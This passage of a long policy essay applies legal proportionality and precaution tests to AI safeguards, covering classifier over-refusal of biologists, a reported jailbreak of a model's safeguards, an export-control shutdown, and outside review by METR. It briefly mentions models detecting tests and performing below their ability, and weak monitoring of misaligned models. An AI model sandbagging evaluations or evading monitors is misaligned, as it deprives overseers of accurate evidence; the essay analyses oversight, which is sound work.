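All of these tests concerned models with the classifiers switched on. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate them. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to the models without classifiers and generated around 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors that hired these contractors did not screen them well enough to stop an attacker. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic.

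When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had a model search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 62 conversations, not counting those by Anthropic's own staff and deliberate safety tests. Employees read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real risk, but it corrected its February assessment from "very low" to "low" and acknowledged that the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps exist. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may significantly help attackers but do not meet its threshold for novel weapons. The company had rewritten that threshold since February. Significant help used to be enough to cross it, but now a model must be able to replace scarce human expertise.

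EU judges require a state to pursue its aim consistently, but they might excuse the gap because Anthropic made a mistake and corrected it. Italy, by contrast, chose to promote its lotteries while prosecuting other bookmakers. Still, Anthropic's mistake lasted for the safeguards' first eleven months, and an attacker who took a contracting job could have avoided the classifiers entirely. The classifiers pass the suitability step for the public product, but the record lacks a test of every route to the model, including those Anthropic's own workers use.

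### Cheaper classifiers and blocked biologists

In May 2025, Anthropic's milder option was to rely on its older safeguards and classify nothing in real time. But people could easily get around those safeguards, so they protected less well than the classifiers. Holding Opus 4 back until the tests were conclusive would have protected better but burdened everyone more. The classifiers therefore pass the necessity step as of the day they went live.

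The May 2025 classifiers would have failed the necessity step once a version was ready that used less computing, was less restrictive and was at least as robust. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) measured a research version that refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or 19 in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic said it had since reduced wrongful refusals significantly, but it described the extra computing for the May 2025 version only as "moderate". By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had a system that flagged 0.05% of live traffic. They report that their first redesign needed about 50% more computing than the old system and that the final one needed a fortieth as much as the redesign. If the old system added 23.7%, the final one adds roughly 0.9% (23.7 × 1.5 ÷ 40), though the old systems in the two studies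 were not identical.

Lower costs also make the balancing step easier. Suppose the first classifiers cost $100 million a year and a successful attack would kill a million people, whose lives economists would value at about $5 million each. The harm would be $5 trillion, so the classifiers are worth their cost if they reduce the annual chance of such an attack by at least 1 in 50,000. If the new ones cost $4 million a year, a reduction of 1 in 1.25 million is enough. Nobody can measure either reduction, but it is much easier to believe that classifiers achieve the smaller one.

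The average refusal rate doesn't show who bears the burden. If one conversation in 100 is about advanced biology and the classifiers wrongly block a fifth of those, the overall rate is only 0.2%. A fifth is realistic for difficult questions. In one experiment, Anthropic's classifiers wrongly blocked 17.9% of a question set that included graduate-level biology, and 21.5% after the company quickly retrained them against new attacks.

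Anthropic addressed this through trusted access. An organization could get an exemption if it already had a relationship with the company, proved it was legitimate, met basic security requirements and had a record of obeying the rules. These requirements are easier for a large drug company to meet than for a graduate student or a small laboratory abroad.

The burden grew with the next generation of models. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A weaker model, Opus 5, answered them instead, a milder restriction than refusal. In August 2026 an update cut these diversions by about 85%, but Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists could not yet use it for research. A new Life Sciences Verification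 Program offers professionals looser safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic argued that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 for everybody by weeks or months.

The evidence of danger grew too. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities available nowhere else. McPhillips reported for CNN that the company also identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that assessors were already underrating the danger in 2025, because they relied on poor benchmarks and assumed that attackers need hands-on skill that no text can teach.

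On Alexy's simple scale, a plausible catastrophe can justify a moderate burden but not a serious one. The 2025 classifiers were a light burden for most people and a moderate one for biologists, so they pass. Fable 5's launch settings were a serious burden for a virologist who had no equally good alternative, and they pass only if evidence shows the danger is more than plausible or if verification is quick. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how many researchers apply for access, how long they wait and how many it turns down.

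### The order against Fable and Mythos

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, three days after the public release of Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in any country. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

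Commerce cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The government didn't publish the letter, and it became public only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

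*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the fuller reasons given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic says a tester found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

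Keeping cyber weapons from hostile states is a legitimate aim, but a judge might ask whether it was the order's real aim. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over blacklisting the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. One official's satisfaction doesn't prove that another had a bad motive, so the order probably passes the first step. A published statement of reasons would have made this much easier to judge. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that the statement could have covered the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other models had the same weakness.

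The order gave some protection, because nobody can attack a network with a model that is switched off. But attackers may have had other tools. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) argues that other models could already do similar things with more sophisticated supporting software, and that rival developers were probably no more than a few months behind. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a critic of the order denied that it improved safety at all. The order's terms would also have let a criminal with a US passport keep using both models.

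The judges in *Bank Mellat* struck down an order that burdened one bank and left comparable ones alone. The government reportedly had no plans at first to restrict models comparable to Fable, but its position improved later in June, when it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Fable order passes the suitability step on the low standard most courts use. The evidence still lacks a comparison showing what Fable could do, with its safeguards bypassed, that rival models could not.

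### Whether a milder order would have worked

The government could have chosen several milder measures:

- It could have given Anthropic a week to build a nationality check, so that American customers kept their access. The flaw would have stayed open for that week.
- It could have restricted only users in the countries that the military-intelligence rule names. Determined users could have disguised where they were.
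- It could have had Anthropic send cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, as the company already did with biology. That would have relied on the kind of safeguard that had just failed.
- It could have allowed access for a list of vetted organizations.
- It could have published a technical standard for all developers, which Mayer Brown mentions as a possible later step. That would probably have taken too long for an emergency.

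The government's best argument is that it had already tried the mildest measure by asking Anthropic to fix the flaw. A judge would have some sympathy for a drastic order on a Friday evening if Sacks's account is right, but if Anthropic's is right, the flaw was too small to justify any of these measures.

Two weeks later the government adopted the vetted list. On June 26 a second letter lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for named organizations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found appropriate safeguards in place. Officials may have needed those two weeks to vet the organizations, but nothing public explains why they could not exempt Anthropic's foreign employees on the first day. Some of those employees may have been the people able to repair the flaw. On the public record, the order probably fails the necessity step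 from the start for those employees, and from soon afterwards for vetted American companies. A dated record of the alternatives that officials considered and rejected could change that conclusion.

### What nineteen days bought

Lutnick withdrew the order on Tuesday, June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. At the balancing step, only the danger the order removed in those 19 days counts in its favor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the flaw added a 1 in 100 chance per year of a cyberattack that would cost $10 billion. The expected loss over 19 days would be about $5.2 million. If half the attackers could have switched to another model, the order would have prevented about $2.6 million of that loss. If the added chance was 1 in 10 and no attackers could have switched, it would have prevented about $52 million in expected losses.

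On the other side, every customer worldwide lost access to two leading models. Legion, a startup that makes software for managing lawsuits, was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada, a U.S. ally. Legion claimed in its lawsuit that each day of the order disrupted its business, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. The government could reply that Anthropic, not Commerce, chose to cut off Americans. A judge would probably still count that loss, because a company that can't tell American users from foreign ones can obey only by cutting off everyone.

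The order may also have had a lasting benefit. It ended after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. If those safeguards keep working for years, their benefit could far outweigh the burden of the 19 days. But without evidence of how serious the flaw was or how much the added safeguards helped, the government would probably lose at this step in a legal system that requires it to justify the restriction.

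No court seems to have decided any of this. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Commerce lifted the order a week later. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* mentions that the complaint cites an independent reviewer who considered the order disproportionate, but Legion's legal argument was that Commerce lacked authority because using a model over the internet is not an export. Commerce had long taken the same view of remote software use, and in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. In Canada or Europe, a restriction without a basis in law fails before a judge considers its aim.

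### The same two measures under precaution alone

The precautionary principle leads to different results depending on the version used. The table includes both the version EU courts apply and the strict version, which requires the developer to prove safety.

| Approach | Anthropic's safeguards, May 2025 | Commerce's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality test | Pass, with doubts about biologists | Probably fails at necessity |
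| Precaution in EU law | Pass | Fails on the public record, but a better-prepared order could pass |
| Precaution with the burden of proof on the developer | Probably not enough to allow the release | Pass, if it also covers rival models with the same flaw |

For Anthropic's safeguards, the EU precautionary principle mainly lowers the evidence needed to act. The German judges who rejected the dragnet search would not accept "We could not rule it out" as sufficient. But Anthropic also had test results and reports from outside experts, and the court in *Pfizer* accepted that kind of scientific evidence without proof of actual harm. The burden on biologists matters less under EU law, because EU judges put health before economic interests.

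The strength of the safeguards matters more. In the paraquat case, the judges wanted proof that the restrictions on a poison made it safe. By that standard, the contractor gap is a much bigger problem than a few wrongly refused questions. Under the strict version, a judge would examine the release itself, not just the classifiers. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so it would have had to prove that the model was safe with its classifiers in place. A forecast that jailbreaks might be available one day in five would probably not have been enough, and customers would have had to wait.

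The precautionary principle initially helps the government defend the order. Officials wouldn't have to settle their dispute with Anthropic before acting, because a credible demonstration by a qualified partner can justify a measure while experts still disagree. EU law would then require a scientific assessment, similar treatment of similar models, a comparison of the consequences of acting and not acting, and a review as evidence came in. The government published none of these. The judges annulled most of the fipronil restrictions because officials had not made this comparison, and the order could be annulled for the same reason. Unlike the failure at the necessity step, this one is fairly easy to fix, because officials could prepare better and issue much the same order again.

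If the developer carried the burden of proof, Anthropic would have had to show that its repair worked before Fable 5 came back. Commerce may in effect have demanded that. But when Commerce lifted the order, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, so other developers could not learn what they would have to prove.

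## Who could apply the test to AI developers

A developer could answer all four questions at every capability threshold without changing anything, because nobody else has to accept its answers. Prussian law limited the police to "necessary" measures from 1794, but no court enforced that limit until the 1880s.

Judges can also impose much of the same discipline without asking the four questions. In 1981 the US road-safety agency scrapped a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers were planning to fit belts that people could detach, and the agency doubted that people would keep them attached. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone and had given no reason for ruling that out. The Court sent the decision back to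 the agency without deciding whether airbags were worth their cost. A year later the agency adopted a new rule that phased in airbags or automatic seat belts.

An independent body that demands reasons and can reject them therefore seems to discipline decision-makers more than the test's questions do. The table compares the bodies that might do this for AI safeguards.

| Candidate | Powers | Access to evidence | Standard of review | Remedy |
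|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models on the EU market | Can demand documents and access to a model | Makes its own assessment | Fines, extra safeguards, withdrawal of a model |
| EU courts | Hear challenges to the AI Office's decisions | The case file and the parties' evidence | Light on complex technical questions, full on fines | Annul a decision or change a fine |
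| US federal courts | Hear challenges to laws and agency decisions | Mostly the agency's own record | From very light to strict, depending on the claim | Strike down a law or send a decision back |
| Company boards and trusts | Approve or block some company decisions | In principle, anything the company knows | Set by the company | Block a decision or replace executives |
| Outside reviewers | Assess and comment | Whatever the company allows | Their own expert judgment | Publicity |

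### The AI Office and the judges above it

Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to test a general-purpose model or appoint experts to do so, and to order the provider to restrict or recall the model. No other candidate combines such access to evidence with such strong remedies. But the Commission has much less power over a model that a company uses only in-house outside the EU, and Anthropic expects sabotage to occur first where in-house use is heavy.

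A developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court. On complex technical questions, EU judges leave officials wide discretion and usually intervene only if the assessment is plainly wrong. They are stricter about how officials reached it. For example, the Technical University of Munich wanted an exemption from customs duty for a Japanese electron microscope it had imported, but the Commission refused because its experts thought a European instrument was just as good. In 1991 the Court of Justice declared the refusal invalid because the experts lacked knowledge of the fields the microscope was for, the university had no chance to explain its needs to them, and the Commission didn't give adequate reasons.

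Judges also examine forecasts more closely. The Commission blocked the packaging company Tetra Laval from buying a maker of bottling machines because it predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to dominate plastic bottles. In 2005 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of that decision, holding that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. The quality of the evidence matters especially when the predicted chain of events is long and uncertain. Most arguments about an AI catastrophe predict such a chain, so the AI Office would have to show its evidence for each link.

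EU courts seldom let private people challenge a decision addressed to somebody else. A developer that thinks an order is too strict can sue, but a citizen who thinks the AI Office let a dangerous model through probably can't. The judges would therefore mostly hear cases about excessive burdens on developers.

### What American judges ask instead

When someone claims that a law violates the US Constitution, the judge first chooses a level of scrutiny. Under the lowest level, which covers most economic regulation, a law survives if the judge can think of any legitimate purpose it might rationally serve, even one the legislature never mentioned. The British Treasury lost *Bank Mellat* partly because its justification had changed, but it would have had little trouble under this rule. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive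 means, much like a demanding version of the necessity step.

Intermediate scrutiny lies between them. The Supreme Court applied it in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) and upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. The court gave substantial respect to the government's predictions about how China might misuse Americans' data.

For AI, the level of scrutiny a court chooses may matter more than the evidence. A rule on how a company secures its models looks like ordinary economic regulation. A rule on what a model may tell people might count as a restriction of speech, but courts haven't settled whether it does.

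Judges hold federal agencies to a different standard and set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency in *State Farm* lost under that standard. Judges consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers can't add better ones later. But the main export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from this review. That may be why Legion challenged the Commerce Department's authority to issue the Fable order and not the order's reasonableness.

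Neither kind of review applies to a private company's own safeguards. A plaintiff challenging them must rely on some other law, as the nonprofits that sued five developers in November found.

### Directors and trustees

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's main business are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit the company promises and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This balancing resembles the last step of the proportionality test, but Delaware judges accept an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty. In a listed company, $2 million in shares is enough. People endangered by a model can't sue under this rule unless they hold such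 a stake.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. But Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally still have the final say. The annual outside audit of the policy covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it decided well.

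Anthropic's staff may be a better source of challenges. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report violations anonymously. They can find weak reasoning that directors would miss, though many of them own shares and they can't overrule anyone.

OpenAI's arrangement gives an internal body more power. Under its 2025 restructuring, the safety committee of its nonprofit foundation can require safeguards and even halt a release, so it can reject the developer's reasons. But outsiders can't judge how well the committee uses this power unless the committee publishes its reasoning.

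### METR's review of October 2026

METR has done more than anyone else to check Anthropic's reasoning from outside. On October 20, 2026, it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report's chapter on misaligned models. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they saw nothing beyond the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

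For a 2025 review, METR obtained extra evidence in writing and in conversation, which led to several revisions of both the review and Anthropic's report (METR, 2025). In March 2026, METR saw five passages that the public version left out and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

Anthropic had argued in a report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Non-public examples also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

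METR therefore accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the case for it. A court that did this would normally send the decision back, even if it suspected that the outcome was correct. The reasons matter here because Anthropic can't rely on limited ability if its next model is much more capable. It will then need the evidence about safeguards and alignment that METR found inadequate.

The same thing had happened in May. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's chapter on automated research and thought the evidence didn't establish that the risk was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no", a significant mistake when only 16 people took part. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. It also updated its review in anticipation of changes to the public report. A reviewer with no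 formal power therefore got something close to what a judge gets by sending a decision back.

The October review had no comparable visible effect. Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to withdraw a model, redo its analysis or even reply when a reviewer finds its reasons inadequate. Five days before the review, Anthropic had already announced closer access for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic with access close to that of its own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

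Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, shares a research center with employees of AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The October review is some evidence against bias, since METR published severe criticism while Anthropic held a veto. Anthropic's policy also bars outside reviewers who have a financial stake in the company or live with someone who works there.

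The point about revocable authority is harder to answer. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written parliamentary question and answer, the British government still maintained on December 3 that its AI Security Institute tests the world's most capable models before release. Both statements can be true if the institute tests most leading models, but a company that can decline reviews may do so when it most needs one.

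### The balancing test for redactions

Anthropic's policy contains a "balancing test", but it applies to redactions, not safeguards. In a full outside review, Anthropic asks the reviewer whether the redactions in the public report strike "a reasonable balance" between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency. The reviewer must also consider whether the redacted passages are material to any disagreement with the report. A reviewer who thinks Anthropic has redacted too much can do no more than object publicly.

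Like the legal test, this one has an aim and a final weighing, but it has no necessity step. Anthropic lists protecting trade secrets, public safety and privacy among the acceptable reasons for a redaction, but it doesn't ask the reviewer whether less secrecy would protect them equally well.

A dispute that began in November shows why that omission matters. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR saw far more in November than in October, when it had seen one document and Anthropic had cut nothing, but readers had to take much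 of the November evidence on trust.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the complete report. Anthropic refused on December 4 in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". The committee's chair replied the same day under the same title (Byrne, 2026), accepting the case for keeping trade secrets out of print but asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

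Byrne's request is a necessity argument. Anthropic's stated reason supports withholding the evidence from competitors, but a confidential copy would also keep it from them unless somebody leaked it. The company could argue that a leak is likely, or offer supervised reading of a paper copy. If it did neither, its refusal would probably fail the necessity step.

Secrecy also makes it harder to develop standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so talk of "auditing" companies is premature. Courts have often had to judge unsettled science too, but they publish their reasons, which later judges can build on or reject. Later evaluators can learn much less from an evaluator who can publish only a conclusion.

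### Whether developers can shape their own scores

One objection to any such review is that developers influence the measurements that determine which safeguards apply. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a company could choose a convenient definition of probability, and could also alter a system's measurable features to get it into a lower risk class.

A company's estimates can decide whether it meets a threshold, even if the company is honest. METR reportedly put Anthropic's progress at 1.97 times the normal pace, against a threshold of 2. If Anthropic had estimated the normal pace 2% lower, the same progress would have been 2.01 times that pace. Anthropic also reworded this threshold in April and July 2026, and its threshold for novel weapons in May. It gave reasons for the changes and later declared the threshold for automated research met, so it doesn't seem to have been trying to avoid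 that result. But a less scrupulous company could make similar changes and give similar reasons.

Reviewers can limit this by fixing the method before anyone sees the result. If a developer changes a threshold, it could report results under both the old and new wording for a year. The reviewer could also choose some of the tests and keep them secret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. Shared assessments like this make it easier to spot when a developer's method is unusually convenient for it. These measures help little if the model detects a test and deliberately performs below its ability, so reviewers also need evidence from ordinary use.

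### "Proportionate" as an excuse

Developers can also use the language of proportionality to defend weak safeguards. A company can sound as if it has weighed the alternatives just by calling a stronger measure "disproportionate". The legal test partly allows this, because its necessity step considers only milder measures. Suppose one filter stops 90% of attacks and costs $10 million, while another stops 99% and costs $11 million. The necessity step gives no reason to reject the weaker filter.

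A reviewer of AI safeguards should therefore also ask whether a stronger measure would protect people noticeably better with little extra burden. The weaker filter fails this test because it saves $1 million but lets through ten times as many attacks. German law has a related ban on too little protection, which courts apply leniently. A reviewer of private companies has less reason to be lenient.

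This reply works only if somebody can reject the answer. Gyges suspects that embedding METR in Anthropic may serve to evade real oversight. Approval from a reviewer with no power can make weak safeguards look respectable, and in that case the developer would do better to call its decision a business judgment.

### Whether review is too slow

A developer may release a more capable model before anyone finishes examining the last one. The EU's General Court ruled on the bee-harming insecticides five years after the Commission restricted them. Even METR's October review appeared more than three months after the July date that Anthropic's risk assessment applied to.

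Some reviews can be done without a full trial. American judges can issue temporary orders within days, and EU judges can suspend a decision while a case continues. In its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. The company also plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research, and a reviewer could work during that time without adding any delay.

Waiting for a review still burdens someone. If a developer can switch a model off, a short review before release and a fuller one afterward may be enough. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the full review should come first, because nobody can recall the copies. A short review will miss things, so any approval based on it should expire soon.

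### A record for each threshold

The record below is a new draft that no developer, regulator or court has adopted. It combines the four legal steps with the safeguards against self-serving answers. A developer would complete it whenever a model reaches a capability threshold. Everything in the example is invented.

| Entry | What the developer writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and safeguard | The ability, the safeguard, and any change to the threshold's wording in the past year | The model can break into well-defended networks unaided. Only verified security professionals may use it for such work. No changes. |
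| 1. Legitimate aim | The danger, the most risk the developer will leave in place, and the baseline | At most a 1 in 1,000 added annual chance of an attack costing over $1 billion, compared with a world that had only the models of 2023 |
| 2. Suitability | Evidence that the safeguard works, and the routes it doesn't cover | Testers with fake credentials got through in 3 of 200 attempts. Contractors' accounts are not covered yet. |
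| 3. Necessity | The milder and stronger measures the developer rejected, with reasons | Screening each request let through 40 of 200 attempts. Turning the feature off would stop them all but shut out 30,000 professionals. |
| 4. Balancing | Who bears the burden, who bears the residual risk, and how good the evidence is for each | Students and hobbyists lose access (good evidence). Network owners bear the residual risk (weak evidence). |
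| Reviewer | A named person, who can dismiss them, and their decision with reasons | Dr. A. Example, whom only the regulator can dismiss. Sent back: close the contractor gap first. |
| Reconsideration | A date, and events that bring it forward | March 1, 2027, or at once after a serious incident or a new way past verification |

To judge suitability, the reviewer in the example would also ask whether the developer's risk estimate relies on the observed success rate of 1.5%. With three successes in 200 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 4% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the estimate relies on 1.5%, the developer needs more tests or a larger margin.

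If the reviewer rejects a record, the stricter protection should stay in place until the developer corrects the record. A developer would have to justify its residual risk before using or releasing the model. If the reviewer finds a milder safeguard that works equally well, the existing one would continue only until the replacement is ready. Excluded users and network owners should both be able to comment before the reviewer decides, since the users know most about the burden and the owners know most about their exposure.

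In the EU, the AI Office could ask for such a record and check it against the model. No US federal body has comparable general powers over models. A large developer could give the record some legal force by writing it into the framework that California's SB 53 requires it to publish and follow. The developer could then be fined if it ignored its reviewer.
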